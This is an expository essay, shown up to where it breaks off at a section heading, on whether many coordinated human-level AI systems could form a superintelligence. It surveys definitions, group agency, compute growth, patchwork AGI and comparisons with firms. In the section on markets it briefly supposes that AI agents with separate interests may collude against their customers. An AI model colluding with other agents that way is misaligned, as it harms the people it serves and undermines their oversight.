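# Artificial superintelligence from many coordinated general AI systems, and why the idea remains untested

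## What counts as superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would far exceed human ability in almost all intellectual tasks, including scientific research and long-range planning. People often imagine it as a single very powerful machine, but it could also be an organisation of a great many AI systems, each about as able as a person, that work together and outdo any group of people. The definitions researchers have offered since the 1960s differ on whether such an organisation would count as a superintelligence.

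A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which developers set by training the program on data instead of writing rules by hand. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns to predict the next word in a passage of text. An *agent* is a model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and uses the result to plan the next step. Researchers compare models and agents on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

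Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, define human-level general AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), as a system about as capable as the median person across most intellectual tasks. They expect the first AGI to have uneven abilities. Current models already beat people at many tasks but are not general enough to count as AGI, so a system that reaches the median on its weakest tasks will be far above it on others.

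Not everyone uses the term this way. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how "AGI", a term a small group of researchers kept in use through the lean 1990s, lost its fixed meaning once companies adopted it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. He dates the arrival of AGI to the first large language models, because anyone could ask them an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of the field, denies that today's models are general at all, because a truly intelligent system would learn more from far less reading. So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, the claim could be true under one definition and false under another.

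### From Good to Bostrom

In an early account of superintelligence, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be uneconomical, but guessed that doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation to support this guess.

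The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom made clear that this covers social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. "Practically every" is slightly weaker than Good's "all", but both definitions compare the machine with the best individual people rather than with organizations such as laboratories or ministries.

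Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not depend on what the system is made of, so a digital computer or an ensemble of networked computers could qualify. Yet he ruled out companies and the scientific community because, he wrote, they are not intellects and they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A network of many AI systems is therefore hard to classify, because it could resemble a computer in its hardware and a company in the way it works.

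### Speed, collective and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms. One of them, collective superintelligence, could in principle include the kind of organisation he had excluded in 1998.

A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's standard example, a software copy of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a millennium of intellectual work in a working day (eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years). Such a mind need not be any cleverer than the person it was copied from. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that OpenAI's Astra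 model did nothing he could not do himself but did it faster, which in Bostrom's terms is a gain in speed but not in quality.

A *collective* superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. No member needs to be superintelligent. Bostrom illustrated it with an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, which has our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 of them alive at once, and its science would advance much faster than ours. Bostrom did not think that a better conference format or a 50% larger world population would come close to meeting the definition.

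Some readers have questioned the genius arithmetic. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so that adding scientists yields almost nothing extra. Another replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. These are forum comments without the data attached, so they settle little. Still, MegaEarth qualifies as a superintelligence only if discovery grows with the number of able people.

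A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. We have no experience of such a mind, so Bostrom compared humans with other animals. He argued that elephants and dolphins lack human abilities because their brains lack features that ours have, not because they think too slowly or are too few. A quality superintelligence would surpass people as people surpass these animals. Bostrom also asked whether an office building full of hack writers could have written *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. If some intellectual problems are like that novel, no number of ordinary minds will solve them unless they first make themselves smarter.

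The three forms suit different work. A collective does best on problems that people can split into parts, work on in parallel and check separately, such as Bostrom's example of building a space shuttle. Speed helps with long chains of steps that each depend on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide concludes that a fast single mind can probably do whatever a comparable collective can, with less communication overhead. It considers one exception, the variety of knowledge and approach within a group, but sets it aside because one fast mind could take up different approaches in turn. That reply works only if the single mind has the same variety to draw on.

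Bostrom added that any of the three forms could in time build the other two, which he called equal "indirect reach". The forms may therefore differ much less in what they can eventually do than in what they can do at the start.

### Reasoning, deciding and breadth

"Smarter than people" covers at least two abilities. Good defined reasoning as logic plus probability: a reasoner starts from prior probabilities, weighs the evidence and arrives at new ones. Decision-making needs something more, namely a view of what the outcomes are worth. The principle of rationality that Good cited tells an agent to maximise expected utility. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, that is

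EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

the sum, over the outcomes, of each one's probability times its value. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a bridge fails this year at 2 per cent, and a failure would cost 400 million. Leaving the bridge open then carries an expected loss of 8 million. If closing it for repairs costs 5 million and removes the danger, the engineer should close it; if closing costs 10 million, the same estimate recommends leaving it open. Better reasoning improves the 2 per cent. It does not tell anyone what a collapse is worth avoiding.

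Good added that a decision should also take into account the time and effort spent thinking, so a rough answer today can be better than a perfect one next month. A system could therefore be superhuman at inference but mediocre at making decisions, because it pursues the wrong ends or deliberates too long. Bostrom described the same gap in groups. A huge, well-coordinated body of knowledge workers might invent almost any technology but still get a few of the largest questions wrong, neglect a danger to its own existence and collapse after a short burst of growth. He still called such a group a collective superintelligence. His 2014 definition of the collective form is based on problem-solving, while his 1998 definition also required general wisdom.

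The other distinction is breadth. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids better than people can. Genewein and colleagues say neither system is ASI, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Musser treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence requires both great breadth and a high level of ability.

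Even within one domain, a win can be misleading. Good pointed out in 1965 that a chess program might beat a grandmaster by using a stored opening trap, which he thought would be a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the back-rank pieces before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions and makes memorised openings useless.

### The expert-collective threshold

The strictest and most concrete definition in current use comes from Genewein and colleagues, who reserve the term ASI for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. These experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An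 ASI would reliably outperform such groups and finish sooner, perhaps in about one year instead of ten.

The comparison group, which one can call the *expert collective*, is an idealisation. Genewein and colleagues compare a system with the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire human population could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". The size of the collective can therefore be reduced to suit the problem, so the system is never compared with a group too large to work well. On a problem that one brilliant person solves best, it is compared with that person.

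The definition fixes the experts' technology at 2010 because human performance improves over time. People with better instruments and textbooks can do more, so a threshold of "better than humans" rises every year. It might even be impossible to cross, because people could match an ASI on any task by building one and giving it the task. Limiting the experts to 2010 technology and ten years prevents this. They have computers and the internet, but not today's AI systems, and ten years would not be enough for them to build an ASI and then use it.

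Bostrom had faced the same difficulty in 2014. Any definition that compares a machine with people has to specify a date for the comparison, and he defined collective superintelligence relative to the performance levels of the early twenty-first century. He observed that world population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so present-day humanity already comes close to superintelligence by the standards of that time.

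Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. Similarly, Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working in very close partnership. The human obsolescence definition sets a higher, possibly much higher, bar because people equipped with AI may keep finding ways to contribute long after the AI has overtaken any unaided group. Genewein and colleagues decided against it, partly because they worried that readers would take the name literally, even though a system that needs no human thinking would still need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

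They use the terms AGI and ASI informally. They treat intelligence as a continuum based on a theoretical universal score, so the exact thresholds matter less than a clear distance between the two.

### When a group counts as one system

Bostrom objected in 1998 that a company is not an intellect. His objection raises the question of when many members form a single thing that has aims and acts on them, which depends little on how capable the company is. Philosophers call such a thing an agent, in a wider sense than the software loop described above.

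In their influential 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent when it forms beliefs and goals of its own, keeps them coherent and acts on them. Adding up the members' opinions is not enough, because the results can be inconsistent. Suppose three officials must approve a drug if, and only if, it is both safe and effective. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but ineffective, and the third thinks it is effective but unsafe. A majority holds that the drug is safe, and a majority holds that it is effective, yet two of the three would vote against approval. To stay consistent, the committee has to adopt some view that most of its members reject, and that view then belongs to the committee rather than simply reflecting the opinions of its members.

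Other writers leave aside what goes on inside the group. The textbook *A General Theory of Intelligence* holds that it makes sense to treat a community as one system when its activity can be analyzed in terms of goals, actions and beliefs. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalize a similar view mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed is a successful way to predict its behavior. The members need no shared plan or leader, and they may even want opposite things, like the buyers and sellers in a market.

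The formal version compares two causal models. In the detailed one, every member makes decisions and has a utility function. In the coarse one, a single decision-maker stands in for the whole group. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if it agrees with the detailed one both without intervention and when somebody intervenes, for instance by changing the members' utility functions. A small example is the actor-critic, a common type of learning algorithm. The actor picks actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic's only objective is to predict the reward accurately. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a one-step version, that the pair can be validly described as a single agent that does.

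They acknowledge that anything, even a stone, is perfectly rational if it is indifferent between all outcomes. So they also require a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two settings.

They then tried the approach on a simulated world of five countries and 1,000 citizens, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A country treated as one agent has the utility function

U = A*q* − B*q*² − D*Q*²,

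where *q* is its own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and A, B and D are constants for that country. Pollution brings a benefit that tails off, and the total does harm. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the outcome with every citizen as a separate player. Then they tested how well a model with only five players, the countries, could predict it. The baseline was a forecast that the change would have no effect.

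Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the effect of their vote on others, treating each country as an agent gave an error of 0.062 summed over the countries, against 1.254 for the baseline. When the median preference decided, the error was 0.142 against 1.248. When one citizen drawn at random decided for the country, treating the country as an agent did worse than the baseline, 5.077 against 4.645. Jørgensen and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept, and the setting favours the result because they gave the countries a utility function of the same shape as the citizens'. Still, the same kind of population behaved like one agent under two voting rules and not under the third, so the difference came from how the members were organised. A group can be a good agent and still be bad at everything it attempts, and the voting rules that made the countries behave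 like agents did not make them more intelligent.

Genewein and colleagues avoid the question of whether a superintelligence is an individual or a collective by setting their bar so high that the distinction hardly matters. They write that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances of a program. If those instances together outperform the expert collective, they qualify as superintelligent.

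### A million average professionals

The definitions give different results when applied to the same case. One hypothetical case is a million copies of an AI program, each as capable as an average professional in any field. Each copy drafts a contract as well as an ordinary lawyer and sizes a beam as well as an ordinary engineer. The copies share a goal and communicate well enough to count as one agent. They run first at human speed and then at 10,000 times that speed.

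Each copy is already more than an AGI in the sense used here, because the median person cannot do these jobs and nobody can do all of them. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence somewhere between AGI and their ASI. A single copy comes close to that. For the million together, the verdicts are these:

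| Definition | At human speed | At 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | No | Unclear |
| Bostrom, 1998: much smarter than the best brains in practically every field | No | Unclear |
| Bostrom, 2014: speed | No | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2014: collective | No | Borderline |
| Bostrom, 2014: quality | No | No |
| Genewein and colleagues: beats the expert collective | Probably not | Unclear |
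| Genewein and colleagues: people add nothing | No | Doubtful |

The only definition that the system clearly meets is also the least demanding. If speed superintelligence requires only an ordinary human intellect running much faster, one fast copy meets the definition and the other 999,999 are unnecessary.

A million copies working at human speed are too few to count as a collective superintelligence, because the world already has far more than a million professionals and Bostrom's standard includes humankind as a whole. At 10,000 times human speed, the copies would do ten billion years of work every calendar year, more than everyone alive could do. Whether that "vastly" exceeds humanity's capacity is debatable, since Bostrom's hypothetical MegaEarth was a million times larger than Earth.

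Even at human speed, a million copies would do a million years of work in their one year, more than three times the 300,000 years that the expert collective's 30,000 members put in over ten years. But the copies are average rather than expert, and adding more of them does not fit ten years of consecutive thought into one year. The higher speed completely solves the problem of consecutive time, because each copy would have 10,000 consecutive years to think, and thirty copies would supply the full 300,000 years of work. The copies' average ability would still be a problem wherever the best human answer depends on an exceptional person.

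That exceptional person is also an obstacle to meeting Good's definition and Bostrom's 1998 definition. A fast copy has nearly three hours to consult its colleagues during each one-second pause in a conversation, so Bostrom's complaint about conversing with the scientific community would no longer apply to it. Scientific creativity is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether an average mind with 10,000 years to work would arrive at general relativity.

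The human-obsolescence definition is the strictest of the comparative definitions. At human speed, a few thousand of the world's best specialists would clearly improve a workforce of average professionals. At the higher speed, the specialists could say very little in the time available, but a single idea that none of the copies would have reached could still make them worth including.

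## The argument that many general systems could add up to a superintelligence

The example of the million professionals simply supposed that the copies exist, share a goal and communicate well. Anyone who expects such a collective to become real has to argue for each of these things. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody builds a human-level general AI system.
2. Its owners can copy it, speed it up and have the copies share what they learn.
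3. There is enough computing power to run a very large number of copies.
4. Well-coordinated groups of such systems outperform their members.
5. This gain extends to virtually all intellectual tasks and is large enough to beat the expert collective.

The conclusion is that the group would be a superintelligence even if no member were cleverer than a person.

Genewein and colleagues make most of this argument in one passage. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than at first, and find it "hard to argue" that this would not be the step from AGI to ASI. Elsewhere they are more cautious, writing that perhaps the main question is whether such groups could handle only a fairly narrow set of problems or most of the tasks in research and development. In the terms used here, they are fairly confident of premise 4 and leave premise 5 open.

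Some of the premises have much more evidence than others. Copying is established, because companies already run many instances of one model at once. The premise about the supply of computing power is extrapolated from the trends of the past decade. It is established that groups of people outperform their members on some tasks. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a preliminary survey, concludes that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence in head-to-head competition. Applying this to AI systems is an extrapolation, because the members of a human group differ from one another in ways that copies do not. The existence of a human-level general system and the claim about virtually all tasks are both assumptions, and the second has the least evidence of any premise.

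The argument also needs all five premises to be true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Superintelligence could still arrive by another route.

### Copying, speed and shared experience

Developers have an AI system's complete program and can run copies of it on any computer that is powerful enough, whereas nobody can copy a skilled engineer, and training another one takes years. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages over biological intelligence that follow from having the complete program, and all six grow as computers improve.

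Half of these advantages would help even a single system. It can take in and produce information much faster than a person can; current language models read several books in seconds. Extra computing power can speed up its thinking, either by running one chain of steps faster or by following many chains at once. Its memory can be far larger than ours, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet.

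The other advantages matter more for a group. A system can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while it is running, and parts of it can run on different kinds of hardware. Engineers can copy its memory along with its code, so a new copy starts with everything the original has learned. They can also pause a copy, store it and restart it later. Identical copies can also learn from each other's experience without anyone having to explain it. A model learns through small adjustments to its numerical parameters, and the copies can average the adjustments each has worked out and all apply the result.

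A firm could expand and shrink an AI workforce in ways it can't with human staff. For example, a firm that needs tax lawyers for three months of the year could train one AI instance on many lifetimes of simulated cases, start 10,000 copies in January and stop them in April, with no loss of skill between seasons.

Copying already works fully today, but sharing experience between copies is more limited. Developers pool learning signals while they train a model, but they normally freeze its weights before releasing it, and Genewein and colleagues count learning on the job among the abilities that current systems still lack. Copies in use therefore share experience mainly as text, such as common notes that each can look up, which is closer to how people share it. Records of experience can also mislead. A copy that studies a log of a doctor's decisions may not see what the patient told the doctor,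 and may then imitate the decisions without the reason for them. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching others act can therefore be insufficient for learning to make decisions.

Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by Neil Lawrence that machines' higher bandwidth could be a disadvantage. People can say and hear very little compared with what they can think. According to Lawrence, this limit forces them to build deep internal models of the world and of each other, and to compress what they know into abstractions. A machine that can transmit everything has less need of abstractions and may never learn to form them. Training on human text gives models many of our abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues do not know whether that is enough.

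### How fast the number of copies could grow

The amount of computing power, or *compute*, that goes into AI has grown steadily for ten years, and Genewein and colleagues split the growth into three factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms reach the same performance with about a third of the compute each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. *Effective compute* is compute adjusted for this last improvement, and its yearly growth is the product of the three:

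1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10. The first two factors together come to 3.75, which is close to a separate figure for growth in the compute used in the largest training runs, about fourfold a year.

If all the growth went into running copies of one fixed system, and each copy went on needing the same amount of effective compute, the number of copies after *t* years would be

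N(*t*) = N(0) × 10^*t*.

One running copy would become 1,000 in three years. After ten years it would become 10 billion, more than the number of people on Earth. Small changes in the yearly rate make a large difference:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Copies after 3 years | Copies after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment stops growing | 4 | 64 | About 1 million |
| Main estimate | 10 | 1,000 | 10 billion |
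| Algorithms improve sixfold a year, not threefold | 22.5 | About 11,400 | About 33 trillion |

Genewein and colleagues cite the sixfold figure for modern models. They also cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year.

The ten-year column deserves considerable scepticism. Investment that grows 2.5 times a year is nearly 16 times larger after three years and more than 9,500 times larger after ten. If the industry started from $100 billion a year, it would be spending over $950 trillion a year by the end, several times the output of the whole world economy. Growth at that rate is conceivable for three years but not for ten. Genewein and colleagues allow for this doubt by giving the version without growing investment, in which the cost of a fixed piece of work falls at least fourfold a year. With a fourfold fall each year, work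 that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Even the three-year figure depends on how people use the compute. Companies may use much of it to train new models, do research or run large simulations. They may also prefer a bigger system to more copies of the old one, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where the second-best system can be useless. The estimate of a threefold gain from algorithms comes mostly from measurements of training, but the argument depends on the same gain in the cost of running a finished model. The evidence on running costs covers fewer years. One estimate for models that anyone can download is also about threefold. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster, by between 5 and 13 times a year, but partly because sellers compete.

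The formula also doesn't specify N(0), the number of copies that can run on the day the first human-level system is finished. If one copy needs an entire data centre, three years of growth give 1,000 copies, and it takes about four and a half years to reach the 30,000 members of an expert collective. If the same data centre can run 10,000 copies from the start, there are 10 million after three years. Nobody knows which is nearer the truth. Any compute the owners use to make each copy think faster is also unavailable for running more copies.

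The premise about computing power is a reasonable extrapolation over a few years but a poor one over ten. It also concerns only the number of systems, and as Genewein and colleagues point out, running more instances does not make any single one more intelligent.

### Services, patchworks and societies

Supporters of the general idea disagree about what the members of the collective would be. Bostrom's version is the least specific, since the members of his collective superintelligence could be people, machines or both. *Superintelligence 5* gives two ways to improve it: adding members and organising them better. He did not tie the idea to AI, so his version does not depend on anyone building a human-level system.

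In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) criticised the field for usually picturing superintelligence as a mind with its own goals, an abstraction borrowed from idealised models of human decision-makers. He pointed out that engineers were actually building systems for particular tasks, and he expected these services to multiply until they covered everything people do. He called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, he explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI. The collective is general because it has a service for every task, including the development of new services, so no single service has to be general. Agents would exist in such a world as useful products, but they would not be central to it.

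Since then, single language models have become able to handle a very wide range of tasks, so covering many tasks no longer requires a separate system for each. But Drexler's point about agency does not depend on this. He said that a technology base is not in itself an agent, and that a collection of services could be superhuman at almost everything without having any goals. Such a collection would not count as one system by List and Pettit's standards.

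*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also starts from agents that are not general. Under its patchwork AGI hypothesis, general intelligence first appears in a network of such agents with complementary skills. Each agent passes a task to whichever other agent does it best. When no agent can do the whole task, they break it up or work on it together.

Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the coordinator combines the results. The network can do financial analysis although no member can do it alone. But the members lack tools more than intelligence. One agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code editor could produce the same report. The example therefore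 shows only that agents can combine their tools, which is a much weaker claim than the argument requires.

The economic side of the hypothesis is more persuasive. For most jobs the best model costs more than it is worth, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that routes work among them. How far this network grows depends on the cost of connecting the agents. Common standards already exist, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate with each other. The network will remain sparse if the remaining costs stay high, but Tomašev and colleagues think it could grow more complex very quickly if they fall to almost nothing.

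The change from a network of agents to a general intelligence might be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if somebody introduces a much better coordinator. It might also go unnoticed, because there would be no single new system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of fields. They would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents hired people for narrow jobs, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

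The patchwork hypothesis doesn't require anyone to build a general system first, but it needs a stronger premise about the group. In the original argument every copy is already general, whereas the patchwork must have a breadth that none of its members has. Even then, the patchwork would only amount to AGI. To become a superintelligence, it would still have to grow until it outperformed the expert collective.

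Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and doubt that intelligence ever belonged to individuals. They call the idea of a single giant mind that improves itself "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". In their account, earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of living together rather than better brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that coordinate over longer periods than any participant can. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and they say the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

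This use of the word is too broad, because a system can outperform its members at one task and be incapable of every other. The accounts did one thing the scribe could not, but they did nothing else, whereas he could raise children, settle a quarrel and cook.

Their other evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others examined two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They found that the models produced something like a conversation, in which distinct points of view raise questions, object, check and reconcile. Longer thinking alone did not explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. To test whether the conversation caused the accuracy, the researchers prompted and amplified it. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, but the conversational habits increase on their own when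 developers reward a basic model only for correct answers.

That is good evidence that an exchange of views helps reasoning, but much weaker evidence for large groups, because the whole exchange took place inside one model. If a single system can debate with itself, letting it think for longer might work as well as buying a hundred more. A test would have to compare the group with a single system given the same total compute.

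Evans and colleagues also expect a different outcome from the one in the original argument. They foresee eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, so the resulting intelligence would grow "like a city" and include us. Such a society might easily outperform any group of unaided people, but that would not show that the AI systems could do so alone. Petter Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly but polemical reply to their essay, describes the coming collective superintelligence of agents as a story that the AI industry likes to tell and leading scientific journals like to spread. He says it rests on the analogy that because people together solve problems no individual can, agents together should do the same.

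### Central direction or a market

Every version needs a way to divide the work and combine the results, either through a central coordinator or through trade among the members.

Large human organisations cannot be fully centralised, because nobody can talk to everyone. If each manager can supervise ten people, an organisation with 30,000 staff needs five levels of managers above them, and information gets lost or distorted at each level. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. If each of the 30,000 sent in a daily report of 500 words, a person would need about 1,000 hours to read the resulting 15 million words. A model that read a 100,000-word book every second would need two and a half minutes. The model would also have to weigh the reports against each other, and Genewein and colleagues mention very long texts as one of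 the things that today's models still handle badly. If the staff are copies of the coordinator, they are also less likely to have different goals from it.

In a market, agents would trade services, and prices or auctions would direct the work. No agent would need to understand the whole system, because each price reflects what others need and can supply. This suits the patchwork hypothesis, which involves many different specialists. But agents with separate interests may collude against their customers or fail to coordinate when it matters. Tomašev and colleagues therefore devote much of their paper to the rules such a market would need, starting with its separation from the open internet and real financial systems.

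Neither a centrally directed set of copies nor a market is clearly better. According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups are more intelligent than individuals mainly because many people can work in parallel and specialists bring different abilities. Centrally directed copies get the full benefit of working in parallel but may gain little from differences in ability. Giving the copies different instructions and background material makes them behave differently, but whether that can replace real diversity is an open research question. A market offers more variety but loses some of the easy cooperation between copies, which was one reason to expect AI groups to do better than human ones.

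### Larger models, new methods and self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, one of which is a collective. Developers might also train larger models on more data, discover new methods, or use AI to improve AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The researchers expect progress on several routes at once. The collective route relies to some extent on all the others.

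Combining general systems into a superintelligence would first require new methods, unless the patchwork hypothesis is right. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus among researchers that current methods will not produce a human-level general system. The missing capabilities include continual learning, a working memory without tight limits, and robust decision-making in changing situations. These may turn out to be modest extensions of current practice, but running more copies of a system that lacks them would not obviously supply them.

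A group of general systems uses compute that could instead go to a larger model. A company with a thousand times more effective compute can run a thousand copies of its old system or build and run a much bigger one. If the bigger system gains more per unit of compute, there is no reason to assemble the group, except for work that splits up easily. Genewein and colleagues list this comparison among the open questions.

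Self-improvement overlaps with the collective route. Even if AI systems are no better at research than humans, many fast copies of them could speed up the development of the next system, although they would still have to wait for experimental results. Genewein and colleagues also describe a cooperative kind of self-improvement. When members specialise, they save resources, which the group can use to support more members and narrower specialities. They remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food. This process has hardly started in current groups of AI agents. The specialists are often the same general model with different instructions, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel.

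The argument matters most if the other routes fail. The ability of single systems might level off near the human level, perhaps because models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones, while effective compute keeps growing. Running more copies would then be the main way to turn extra compute into extra ability, because letting one model think for longer helps today but the benefit levels off fairly soon. Whether superintelligence was possible would depend on how well groups of systems work together. If the other routes succeed, the members of a group will themselves be superhuman. Such a group could pass the expert-collective threshold with ordinary teamwork, so its success would be little evidence of whether human-level members would have been enough.

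### Whether firms and states are already superintelligent

People sometimes object that collective superintelligence is nothing new, because companies and governments already do what no individual can. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related comparison, arguing that hypothetical superintelligent machines sound much like modern capitalism because both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore everything else that people value. Scott Alexander accepted the resemblance in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) but explained it more broadly. Evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a future superintelligence would be another non-human optimiser. On his account, they share a way of pursuing a goal. Evolution pursues its goal this way without thinking at all, so the resemblance is not evidence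 of intelligence.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that combining people improves performance much more on some tasks than on others. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could alone, because thousands of people can work on the parts at the same time. But in 2010, before computers had mastered Go, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at the game than let its strongest player choose the moves, and it would have lost to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat "the World", a large public team. A company also has no advantage in speed. AISafety.info points out that no number of people can write an operating system in one minute. It adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, though Einstein did it.

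The same limits apply to a state, which is larger than a firm but also made up of people who think at human speed. Firms and states are therefore superhuman at work that can be divided into pieces one person can handle. At other work, they are about as good as their best members, or worse. Their example supports premise 4 but is evidence against premise 5.

The usual reply is that human organisations are a poor guide because groups of AIs would not have the same limits. Arbital lists the differences between a company and a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI could run much faster than any company. It could add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, whereas a company has to hire strangers with their own ambitions. It could improve its own basic algorithms, which a company cannot do to its employees' brains. It could also give a hard problem to one very large mind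 with high internal bandwidth, whereas a company can only add more people who have to talk to each other.

From this list, the argument about many human-level systems can use speed and perfect cooperation, which would remove much of what makes large organisations slow and wasteful. It can't use better algorithms or one very large mind, because a system with those would no longer be at human level. Those advantages belong to the routes through self-improvement and larger models. By itself, the reply shows that a group of copies could be a far better company than any we have, but not that the group could win the game of Go that the company lost.

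Copying creates a difficulty that companies do not have, because identical copies have no best player. Microsoft reaches the level of its best player because its employees differ. A million copies can make a million attempts and keep the best one, but somebody has to recognise which it is. The argument is therefore much stronger when the copied system is already exceptional. The problem would be smaller on tasks where an uneven first AGI is already far above human level.

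One reader of the AISafety.info article questions whether organisations have to be limited in this way. The reader argues that, with clever enough organisation, human-level members might go beyond working side by side and act together as parts of a greater mind, with a depth or speed that none of them has. This is conceivable, since brains consist of cells that cannot think. But the comment gives no example of such an organisation, and existing companies do not come close to being one.

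The gap is widest in strategy. Arbital argues that running a company is more like playing Go than designing aircraft, and that companies often make worse strategic decisions than their own chief executives would. This is partly because managers may fear lawsuits or avoid effort, which copies of an AI system with a shared goal might not do. But the copies would still need a way to combine their strategic judgement. Prediction markets combine many people's forecasts by having them bet on an outcome and using the price as the estimate. Arbital identifies no comparable method for combining many people's strategic judgement into a plan better than the best of them could make, and faster communication between the members does not provide one.

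## When a group outperforms its members

A group can outperform its members by outvoting individual mistakes, by making many attempts and keeping a good one, by dividing up the work, or by combining members who get stuck in different places. Each method has a simple mathematical model whose conditions a million copies of one AI system may or may not meet.

### Outvoting mistakes

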